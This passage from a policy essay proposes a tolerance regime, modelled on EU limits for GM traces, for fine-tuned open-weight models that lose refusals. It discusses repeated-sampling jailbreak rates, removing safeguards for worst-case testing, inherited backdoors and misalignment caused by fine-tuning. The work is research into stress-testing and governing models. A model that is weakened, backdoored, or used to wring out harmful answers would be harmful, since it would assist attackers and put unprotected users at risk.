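A smaller share of GM material normally means less exposure, but a low failure rate in a model is less reassuring because a user can ask again and may need only one answer.

Suppose a model answers a particular dangerous request with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

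If *p* is 0.1%, 1,000 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of 63%, and 5,000 attempts with a probability of over 99%.

The formula requires the rate for a single request, but testers usually report an average over many requests, and models with the same average can pose very different risks. The table shows three ways a model could have an average rate of 0.1%, and the share of requests it would answer at least once in each case.

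| How the 0.1% arises | 1 attempt per request | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every request has a 0.1% chance | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| One request in ten has a 1% chance, the rest none | 0.1% | 6% | 10% |
| The model always answers one request in 1,000, and never the rest | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Real models are somewhere in between. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly tried to get harmful answers. The average success rate approached 100% much more slowly than it would have if every request had been equally easy. The 63% figure is therefore right for a single request with a 0.1% success rate, but too high for a test set whose average success rate is 0.1%.

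In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect directly by giving five open-weight chat models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. They first had each model answer by choosing the likeliest word at every step, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request with the usual randomness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
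| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these models would pass a 2% limit on harmful single answers, although two of the four eventually gave a harmful answer to most of the requests.

Another AI model judged the answers, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, and these mistakes were spread evenly, 63% of requests would seem to have produced a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge made fewer mistakes than that, at least on Olmo's answers, but errors could still explain part of the increase for the other models.

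An answer can also sound harmful but be useless. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test with 50 harmful goals and 100 attempts at each, again with no special prompt. By manual inspection, which the paper calls informal, about 42% of the goals succeeded at least once. Automatic scoring methods gave sharply different results, partly because some counted incoherent text as a success if it contained no refusal.

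A user who gets one good answer among 1,000 still has to recognise it. This is easy for some requests, since anyone can run malicious code to see if it works. Recognising a correct laboratory procedure may take expertise the user lacks. Repeated attempts are therefore a much bigger problem for some capabilities than for others, and a single percentage for all harmful requests would not reflect this difference.

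A regulator could respond by setting the limit low enough to allow for repeated attempts. To keep the chance of success in 1,000 attempts below 5%, the model would have to answer the request less than once in about 19,500 attempts. Measuring such a low rate by sampling the model directly takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer when the tester can change the model's weights. They altered each model's internal activity to make it more willing to comply, then sampled answers from the altered version. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the altered version, so an answer that was a hundredth as likely from the original counted as a hundredth. The results matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

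However, the estimate applies to only one wording of the request. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) adds that the risk is often concentrated in the few requests most likely to succeed, which a small test set may not contain. The paper gives a method for extrapolating from a small test to much wider use. When the method was used to extrapolate from 900 samples to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts this accurate would help a regulator notice a problem, but they are far too imprecise to show whether a model is just above or just below a limit.

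The reasoning behind small GM tolerances is weak support for tolerating a rare failure in a model. A trace of an approved maize in bread stays a trace, but a low failure rate mainly affects how many attempts a determined user needs. StarLink maize is a closer parallel, and regulators refused to set a tolerance for it because they knew of no safe level.

### Farmers who searched for the rare seeds

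Repetition has a counterpart in farming, because a farmer can also search a mixed lot for GM seeds. Suppose a farmer buys a lot in which one soybean in 200 is genetically modified to tolerate a herbicide, which is below the EU's 0.9% threshold. The farmer plants the lot and sprays the field, and only the tolerant plants survive. If each of them yields 40 beans, the harvest is only a fifth of the quantity planted, but nearly all of it is GM. After another season, the farmer has eight times the original quantity.

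Percy Schmeiser, the Canadian farmer who lost a patent case over saved seed, did something like this with canola. He had never bought Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant variety, but five nearby farmers were growing it. According to a summary by the Supreme Court of Canada, in 1997 he sprayed Monsanto's herbicide Roundup around power poles and in roadside ditches for routine weed control. *Monsanto Canada Inc. v. Schmeiser* (2004), the court's judgment, records that he also sprayed about three acres of his own canola, and that about 60% of the plants survived. He harvested that patch and stored its seed separately over the winter. In March 1998 Monsanto told him it believed he was growing its canola without a licence. He still had the seed treated for planting, and sowed about 1,000 acres. Between 95% and 98% of the resulting crop was herbicide-tolerant.

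The trial judge accepted that stray seed might have reached the farm without Schmeiser's knowledge, but found that this could not explain such a pure crop. On appeal, the majority of the Supreme Court started from the general rule that a patent case depends on whether the defendant used the invention, whatever the defendant intended. A business that possesses a patented thing is presumed to use it, but a farmer could rebut this presumption by showing that the plants were "accidental and unwelcome". Schmeiser could show neither of the two things the judges gave as examples of suitable evidence: that he had acted quickly to have the plants removed, and that their concentration was no higher than one would expect from seed that had blown in.

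Four of the nine judges dissented in part because they thought a patent on genes and cells didn't cover growing the whole plant. Even the majority found that Schmeiser owed Monsanto none of his profits, because he had sold the crop as feed and earned no more than he would have from ordinary canola. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment in Appeal* (2004) therefore set aside the $19,832 awarded at trial.

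Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, searched for the trait more systematically. According to the US Supreme Court's judgment in *Bowman v. Monsanto Co.* (2013), reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, he bought soybeans from a grain elevator, which sells grain for food and feed. Most local farmers grew Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybeans, so he could expect many of these to be tolerant too. He planted them, sprayed the field with herbicide and saved seed from the surviving plants. He harvested eight crops this way and had to pay Monsanto $84,456.

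Bowman argued that the plants had made the copies because soybeans sprout by themselves. The justices rejected what they called the "blame-the-bean defense" because he had controlled the reproduction at every stage. They limited their ruling to his situation and left open cases in which a product copies itself outside the buyer's control.

The two rulings are relevant to AI because of how the courts treated deliberate selection, although neither ruling concerned safety or set a threshold. By the same reasoning, a person who asks a model for the same dangerous instructions 1,000 times and keeps the one useful answer can't blame chance for that answer.

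A developer might also select a weakened model without meaning to. Cao and colleagues found that training runs with the same data and settings can differ widely in how much they weaken refusals. A developer that made several such runs and published the one its testers found most helpful could easily publish the one that refused least. It would not have known, but the Canadian trial judge's test was whether Schmeiser "knew or ought to have known" what he was planting, and a developer that compares versions for helpfulness could also compare their refusals.

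The Canadian judges' point about concentration doesn't apply to model weights. Stray seed usually leaves a small share of GM plants in a field, so a 95% share is good evidence that somebody planted them on purpose. In models, accidental changes can be as large as deliberate ones. For example, harmless training left one version of Ministral-8B answering nearly all harmful requests. To tell accident from design, a regulator would have to rely on the training data, the developer's records and what the developer did after learning of the problem.

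### Copies that don't fade

A GM plant can reproduce where nobody sowed it, which a file can't do. But people can copy weights exactly and at almost no cost, and the copies never deteriorate. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models "come with no undo button".

Seed recalls have also been incomplete, but StarLink became very rare within a few years because farmers had stopped planting it and people and animals were eating what remained. When the EU gave several discontinued GM crops a temporary tolerance, it could expect their traces to dwindle in the same way. Model weights aren't consumed when people run them, so this reason for a temporary tolerance doesn't apply to them.

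Older models lose users to newer ones. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. If a company publishes a faulty fine-tune and withdraws it a month later, most ordinary users will probably move on, so withdrawal still helps. It is much less effective against people who want the faulty version, since they only need someone to have kept a copy. Licence terms are a weak substitute for recall. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this.

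A fault can also persist after the model it arose in is withdrawn. All the later generations of the IBM model that Laufer and colleagues traced came from two fine-tunes. If one of those two had carried a hidden fault, taking it down would not have repaired the models that other people had already built on it. Many derivatives have no documented parent, so the developer could not have warned everyone affected. A check before release therefore matters more for weights than for seed, and a tolerance that relies on cleaning up afterwards is harder to defend.

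### Who could have avoided it?

Someone chooses to make each derivative model and could test it before publishing, whereas pollen drifts without anyone's decision. It therefore seems hard to excuse a fault in a derivative as "technically unavoidable".

GM traces also depend on people's decisions about field distances, seed suppliers and cleaning the harvester, so model weights differ less from seed lots than they seem to. A regulator could ask whether a developer took appropriate steps, which is the test EU law applies to food producers, and the answer would depend on the particular fault.

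Developers can usually avoid large losses of refusal, since a side-by-side test with the base model would reveal them. If the fine-tune does badly, the developer can change the training data, repeat the run or decide not to publish. Özcan and colleagues warn that such losses may go unnoticed because standard evaluations often miss them, which is a reason to require a suitable test. A developer who ran one and still published a model with much weaker refusal would have no excuse.

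A developer whose model inherits a backdoor from another model, however, may have chosen a reputable teacher model, filtered its outputs and run every available test without hitting the trigger. "Technically unavoidable" is a fairly accurate description of such a backdoor, and a regulator would gain little by punishing the developer. The exemption for unavoidable contamination therefore still makes sense for model weights, although it would excuse far fewer developers than farmers. The faults it excuses are also the hardest to find and could be among the most dangerous, so regulators would have to decide separately whether the model should stay available, even when the developer is not to blame.

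### Has anyone judged the trait safe?

The 0.9% labelling exemption applies only to GM events that the EU has already approved. Safeguards in an AI model, by contrast, often exist because the developer considered a capability dangerous and trained the model to withhold it. When harmless fine-tuning weakens the model's refusals, it may expose a capability that the developer judged unsafe.

Regulators could try to approve models first and tolerate small deviations afterwards, as they do with GM crops. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether approval could work for AI at all. Their example is the FDA, which makes companies test new medicines and decides from the results whether they may sell them. They discuss the most advanced models, but most of the difficulties they describe are greater for derivatives. GM crops meet the main conditions rather well:

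| What approval requires | GM crops | Derivatives of open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A clearly defined product | One event, with its own code and test | Any fine-tune, merge or compressed copy may behave differently |
| Known firms | Mostly large seed companies | Anyone with a suitable computer |
| Known risks that tests can measure | Toxicity, allergy and nutrition | No well-established indicators of catastrophic risk |
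| Testing and development that regulators can observe | Permits and records for field trials | A person can fine-tune a model in private |

The difficulty of defining the product also makes it harder to learn from incidents. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all received the same drug or implant. If a fine-tune of Llama gives someone dangerous advice, it's unclear what the incident implies about other fine-tunes. It would be just as hard to extend approval of the base model to them.

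They also worry that companies that use or adapt a model have less expertise and money for testing than its original developer, and no access to confidential information about it. Open weights remove part of this problem, since anyone can examine the model itself, but a modifier will still rarely have the original training data or the developer's own test results.

The biggest difficulty is that, as Carpenter and Ezell argue, nobody may be able to assign probabilities to some harms from advanced AI, and others may not have occurred to anyone yet. Drug regulators, by contrast, know from long experience to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it occurs. A tolerance assumes that regulators know roughly how much of something is acceptable, so this uncertainty weakens it at least as much as it weakens approval regulation.

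Carpenter and Ezell stress that they have not shown approval regulation to be impossible for AI. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Regulators began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them, although Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this is risky if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Follow-up can be weak even in a mature system. Companies promised 85 further studies of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of these commitments. Follow-up might be just as weak if a tolerance for AI models depended on developers reporting small faults after release.

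There is still a reasonable argument for tolerating some lost safeguards in unapproved models. Anyone can already download thousands of models whose makers removed the refusals on purpose. Another model built on the same base that lost its refusals by accident gives a determined attacker almost nothing new. Event 32 was similar, because the main buyers had already accepted a close relative.

But that relative had passed a safety review, whereas the weakened models are available without having passed one. The argument also covers only people who go looking for harmful help. A teenager who uses a company's homework assistant hasn't chosen a model without safeguards, but would still lose their protection. If the fine-tuning also made the model more capable, for instance in chemistry, the older weakened models would no longer be a fair comparison.

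The EU's treatment of unapproved crops, with its narrow exceptions for assessed material, is a better guide for model weights than the 0.9% rule. A model could qualify for a comparable exception if its developer had tested it with the refusals removed and found no dangerous capability.

### Few originators, many users

The two supply chains do have a similar structure. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works for medicines partly because the number of firms is manageable. Agriculture has never had that advantage beyond the seed companies, because a few companies develop GM events but a vast number of farmers, merchants and food manufacturers then handle them. Similarly, a few developers make the popular open-weight base models, while Özcan and colleagues count more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face.

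A farmer can't tell by looking whether a bag of seed contains a GM trace, and a company that fine-tunes a model can't tell whether an earlier teacher model passed on a hidden behaviour. Both depend on choices made earlier in the supply chain. GM law requires the company at the start of the chain to supply a test that everyone after it can use. This arrangement suits open-weight models better than requiring every small developer to seek its own approval.

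Tests supplied by the original developer would not be enough by themselves. Farmers and merchants can spread a GM event but can't create one, so a laboratory with tests for the known events can look for whatever the seed companies have declared. But someone who fine-tunes a model can give it a fault that the base model never had, such as the broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues produced by training on insecure code. The original developer could supply a test for each safeguard it had built in, but it would have had no reason to supply one for a fault introduced later.

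## What would a tolerance regime for modified models look like, and would it work?

The most promising design would follow the order of EU food law, which requires a GM crop to be approved before small traces of it are excused. The developer of a base model would have to show that the model is acceptable even without its safeguards. People who modified it could then publish their versions even if refusals had weakened slightly by accident, provided they had taken care.

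### Assessing a base model without its safeguards

OpenAI did an assessment of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that refusal rates describe only the released version of a model. They therefore trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time.

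OpenAI kept these altered versions private and tested whether they reached its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded they did not. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss.

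The released model scored zero on one test about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training removed its refusals, it scored higher than the human experts. We can therefore learn very little from a high refusal rate about which capabilities a modification might accidentally expose.

This kind of assessment also covers capabilities that a model gains by accident. Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning a model for ordinary science or security work could also increase its dangerous skills. A developer who deliberately pushes those skills as far as possible will probably go further than most accidents would.

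Other developers have since adopted the approach. The AI company Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, to comply with harmful requests. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open-weight models did. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release.

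In November 2026, the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI turned the idea into a general rule. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for versions that others might make from it, including "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants". The developer may publish the weights.
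- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release.

Tse and colleagues list accidental loss of safeguards among the risks but propose no numerical limit for derivatives. But their green zone would be a good entry condition for such a limit. The safety review would come before any trace appeared, as it does under the Codex guideline.

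Staged release could serve as the field trial. Z.AI let vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model first, then widened access, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines describes a further stage in which customers fine-tune a model on the provider's computers without receiving the weights. A developer could use that stage to see how often ordinary customers accidentally weaken the model's refusals, while it can still change the model.

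### How far to trust the assessment

Even a worst-case assessment can miss something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a determined attacker might elicit more capability from the model.

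A tolerance for AI should require an absolute standard, not just a comparison with existing models. OpenAI considered both the absolute threshold and what other open-weight models could already do, while Thinking Machines relied mainly on the comparison. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any of them looking like a large step. The GM precedent also supports an absolute standard, since the EU doesn't approve a GM crop merely because an equally risky one is already on sale.

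An assessment would also need to expire much sooner than a GM authorisation, which lasts ten years. In summer 2025, OpenAI's most capable released models were still well below its High threshold for cybersecurity. By September 2026, the company had a model at the next level, "Critical", according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. That model is closed, but Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months. If the gap stays that small, developers could have open-weight models with similar abilities in 2027. Those models would be unlikely to qualify for the green zone, so the regime might cover fewer and fewer of the best models.

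Tse and colleagues also recommend new tests after any material change in a model's training data, methods, architecture or tools. A sensible version for derivatives would end the exemption when a modifier adds substantial training in one of the assessed fields. A model fine-tuned on chemistry would then need its own assessment, but one fine-tuned for customer service would keep the exemption.

### The rest of the rule

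A limit on lost refusals would still be useful for green-zone models, because these assessments concentrate on catastrophic harm. A model that can't help build a weapon can still help a scammer or give a teenager advice on self-harm. The limit would mainly protect ordinary users, who could otherwise unknowingly choose a model with weakened refusals.

| Part | Possible rule for derivatives | Closest GM counterpart |
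| --- | --- | --- |
| What qualifies | Derivatives of base models that an independent body has found acceptable without safeguards | Approved events |
| Unit | Harmful compliance, compared with the original base model | Share of GM material in one ingredient |
| Limit | A rise of five percentage points | 0.9% |
| Proof of care | A test before publication, and records of the training data and any attempted repair | Appropriate steps to avoid GM material |
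| Reference test | The base developer supplies prompts, settings and a calibrated judge | Detection method and reference material |
| Lineage record | The modifier names the base, any merged models and any teacher models | Traceability documents |
| Label | A mark for derivatives that pass | A voluntary non-GM label |
| Above the limit | No mark | GM label |

Hubs would not host derivatives of a base model that had failed the assessment. If nobody had assessed an older base model, its derivatives could not earn the mark until someone did.

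The five-point limit is a judgement, but the experiments by Cao and colleagues give it some support. In the five models where different training data had clearly separate effects, training on maths and medical examples never raised harmful compliance by more than four points, while training on everyday instructions raised it by at least ten. A limit between four and ten points would catch the serious increases without failing a developer over trivial ones.

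Each modified model has to be compared with the original base model. If modifiers compared it only with its immediate parent, ten rounds of fine-tuning could each increase the share of harmful requests answered by four percentage points and pass, although the total increase would be 40 points. For a merged model with several bases, the regulator could use the base that answers the fewest harmful requests. Otherwise, a developer could make a weakened model look acceptable by merging it with a base that answers more of them.

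Both comparisons depend on the lineage record, which provenance tests could partly check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that provenance tracking helps attribute misuse but can't prevent it. Attribution is more useful for accidents, since a hub that finds a fault in one model could warn everyone who built on it.

Requiring proof of care should not discourage testing, as the German agency's treatment of the cereal maker could have. A modifier who records a small rise in capability should therefore keep the exemption after trying a reasonable remedy, such as different training data or a repair patch. A modifier who never tested the model would not get the mark.

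Labels could also advertise models with weak safeguards. A warning that a derivative answers 40% of harmful requests would help swindlers find it as well as helping parents avoid it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, so a public list of models without safeguards could help these users find one. A search for "uncensored" already provides such a list, but there is little reason to extend it. Marking only the derivatives that pass avoids most of this problem, because an unmarked model may have weak safeguards or may just be untested.

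The mark also means that modifiers would gain little by passing off deliberate removal of refusals as an accident. Someone could remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on everyday instructions, then claim not to have known the effect. But the model would fail the test regardless of intent, and would not get the mark. A regulator would need to investigate intent mainly when a modifier had displayed the mark falsely or hidden training data meant to remove refusals.

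### What happens to a model that is within the limit?

For some uses, such as homework assistants, a regulator might want a stricter limit: the model must answer fewer than 1% of harmful requests. A simple test would be to draw 299 harmful requests at random and reject the model if it answers any of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 299 as the number that keeps the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%:

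0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05

The test would therefore reject such a model about 95% of the time. But a model that fails on 0.7% of requests, and so meets the standard, has little chance either:

0.993²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.12

It would pass only about 12% of the time. To be 95% sure of passing, a developer would need a model that failed less than once in about 5,800 requests, far stricter than the official limit.

As with seed lots, the remedy is to run more tests and allow some failures. Under each plan below, a model at the 1% limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

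| True failure rate | 299 prompts, no failures allowed | 3,000 prompts, up to 20 failures | 10,000 prompts, up to 83 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 74% pass | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 41% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.7% | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| 1.0% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

Even with ten times as many prompts, the 0.7% model passes slightly less than half the time. It would need about 10,000 prompts to pass reliably, because 0.7% is so close to 1%.

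Industrial inspectors handle this by choosing two quality levels, one that should nearly always pass and one that should nearly always fail. STAT T&E COE's *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk* (2013) gives an example in which inspectors test 86 items and accept the lot if no more than 12 fail. A lot with 10% defective items passes about 90% of the time, and a lot with 20% fails about 90% of the time. The sample can be small because the two levels are far apart. A regulator of AI models could save developers a lot of testing by also setting its two levels far apart.

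Repeating a prompt helps a tester find requests that a model only sometimes refuses, but it cannot replace testing many different prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that relying on a single answer per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B misclassified about 7.5% of prompts, and recommends at least three answers to each. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), estimates for a prompt settled after about 20 to 50 answers. However, 100 answers to each of 100 prompts are not 10,000 independent trials, and the result may be a poor guide to how the model handles other requests.

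### What the test costs

One graphics processor could produce 10,000 answers in only a little over an hour, assuming each answer is 400 tokens long and the processor generates 1,000 tokens a second, a plausible rate for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Judging them accurately costs much more. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for an AI judge's mistakes. People check a small sample of the answers to estimate how often the judge is wrong, and the tester adjusts the limit accordingly:

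*α*′ = *f* + (*t* − *f*) *α*

Here *α* is the true limit, *t* is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. If the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.5%, it will flag about 1.4% of the answers from a model exactly at the 1% limit. A model that gave no harmful answers would still fail the 299-prompt test 78% of the time because of the judge's false alarms.

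The tester also has to subtract a margin for uncertainty about the judge. Suppose people have checked the judge on 1,000 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones. With the method of Feng and colleagues, a model that gives 10,000 answers would pass only if the judge flagged fewer than about 0.98% of them. The judge would flag about 1.13% of the 0.7% model's answers, so that model would usually fail. Checking too few answers removes most of the benefit of the larger sample.

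Checking those 1,100 answers at two minutes each takes about 37 hours, nearly a working week. A large company could easily absorb the work, but a hobbyist would probably give up. It makes more sense for the base developer or a public laboratory to calibrate the judge once and share it, with occasional checks on derivatives whose answers look unusual.

A five-percentage-point limit on the rise is much easier to test. Suppose the base model answers 3% of harmful requests and the tester gives each model 1,000 prompts. A test that wrongly passes 5% of derivatives at the limit will correctly pass more than 90% of those with a two-point rise. The judge's false alarms also largely cancel out because they affect both models. The strict 1% limit would therefore suit only a few sensitive uses.

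No practical number of prompts is enough to measure the rate of very rare failures. Kaur considers a test to distinguish one failure rate from another half as high. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would shift the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. Kaur concludes that evaluators have to rely on other kinds of evidence for such harms. This is the main reason to assess the most dangerous capabilities with the safeguards removed, instead of trying to show that the safeguards almost never fail.

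### Tuning to the test

If the prompts were public, a modifier could train a model to refuse them and little else. A laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping a large private collection of prompts and drawing a new random sample for each test.

The regime would also have to limit retakes. A model that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-prompt test on a single attempt, but about a 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A developer could also get 14 attempts by training 14 versions with different random seeds and submitting them all. If every attempt were registered, the laboratory could require a larger sample from developers who submitted repeatedly.

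A model could pass by refusing almost everything, so the test must also include harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both harmful and harmless requests. It combines four public evaluations with the firm's own test of whether refusals survive common adversarial techniques. A regulator could start from a similar index, but developers can train on the public evaluations.

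### Hobbyists and borders

The rules should be simple enough that someone who fine-tunes a model over a weekend can comply without specialist staff. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for research into which evaluations are equally effective, so that regulators can choose the least burdensome. For derivatives, the obvious candidate is an automatic test that the hub runs when a model becomes popular. The model's maker would only have to name the base model.

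Casper and colleagues warn that hubs already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules. The number and variety of models would make testing hard, and tests that involve fine-tuning each one would be expensive. A simple refusal test needs much less computing. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 answers take about seven minutes. Testing all 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads would occupy about 15 processors for a month, if they were all text models with 8 billion parameters. Running the judge would add to that time, and larger models would take longer, but the computing cost seems manageable for a company of Hugging Face's size.

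National borders are a more serious problem for hosting bans than for the mark. If one hub rejects a modified model, the modifier can upload it to a hub in another country. The EU could inspect American rice at its ports, but it has no comparable checkpoint for model files. Tse and colleagues note that even within the same hub, use restrictions on an original model don't reliably carry over to derivatives that other people upload.

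The mark needs less enforcement because it appeals to people who want to keep their safeguards. A company that sells a customer-service assistant has a commercial reason to choose a marked model, wherever the model's maker lives. Countries could also accept each other's assessments of base models, much as the Codex guideline lets an importer start from another country's safety review. None of this would stop someone who wants an unsafe model, so the regime can't replace the decision whether to release the base weights.

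### Alternatives

Zero tolerance for the gravest capabilities would be compatible with this regime, which excuses nothing in a base model that fails its assessment. But it is difficult to show that a capability is absent. Refusal tests can't show this, so the developer would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model. The experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that filtering the training data can largely do this, although a search tool could still supply the missing knowledge.

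The failure of filtering in the gpt-oss test is weaker evidence against this approach than it might seem. Wallace and colleagues found little difference in performance between gpt-oss and a model trained on about twice as much biology-related data, but halving the data is a much milder measure than removing the hazardous part completely.

Another alternative is liability without a threshold, which would let courts decide after the harm whether a modifier had been careless. This suits cases that no test anticipated. But a fraud victim may never find out which derivative generated the message, whereas the rice farmers could identify Bayer and document their acreage. Many modifiers also couldn't pay for serious harm.

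AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects that open developers could face uncertain liability "with no clear path to compliance". It also criticises thresholds for creating a "regulatory cliff", where a model slightly over the line suddenly faces heavy duties. A tolerance could ease the first problem if a passed test counted as evidence of care. The cliff would also be much smaller, because a model over the line would lose a mark rather than permission to be published. But a passed test should not give immunity, because a modifier may know about a fault that the test missed.

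A regulator could instead put the duties on base developers and hubs. *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes that each party answer for what it controls. Model developers would be responsible for testing and release, hubs for information about a model's origin, and product builders for what the finished system may do. By the same principle, whoever modifies a model would answer for the fine-tuning data, which neither the base developer nor the hub controls.

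These duties could work without a limit. Base developers would supply a test, hubs would run it and show the results, and users would decide what they wanted. This would be cheaper than a full tolerance regime, and regulators would not have to argue about whether five points is the right limit. But every user would have to interpret the scores, and the hub would in effect be publishing a list of weak models, which the mark is meant to avoid.

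Finally, governments could leave derivatives unregulated. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them. The AI Frontiers essay argues for openness unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk. It reports more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, so even a small duty for each would create a large total burden. However, the essay accepts that governments could require outside evaluations of the most advanced models before release.

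Having no further rule is a serious option for derivatives of a model that has passed a worst-case assessment. The gravest risks have already been reviewed, deliberately weakened versions will probably be available anyway, and companies can test the models they use. The case is much weaker when nobody has assessed the base model, because a customer of a small company that fine-tuned it for an unrelated purpose could be the first to discover a dangerous capability.
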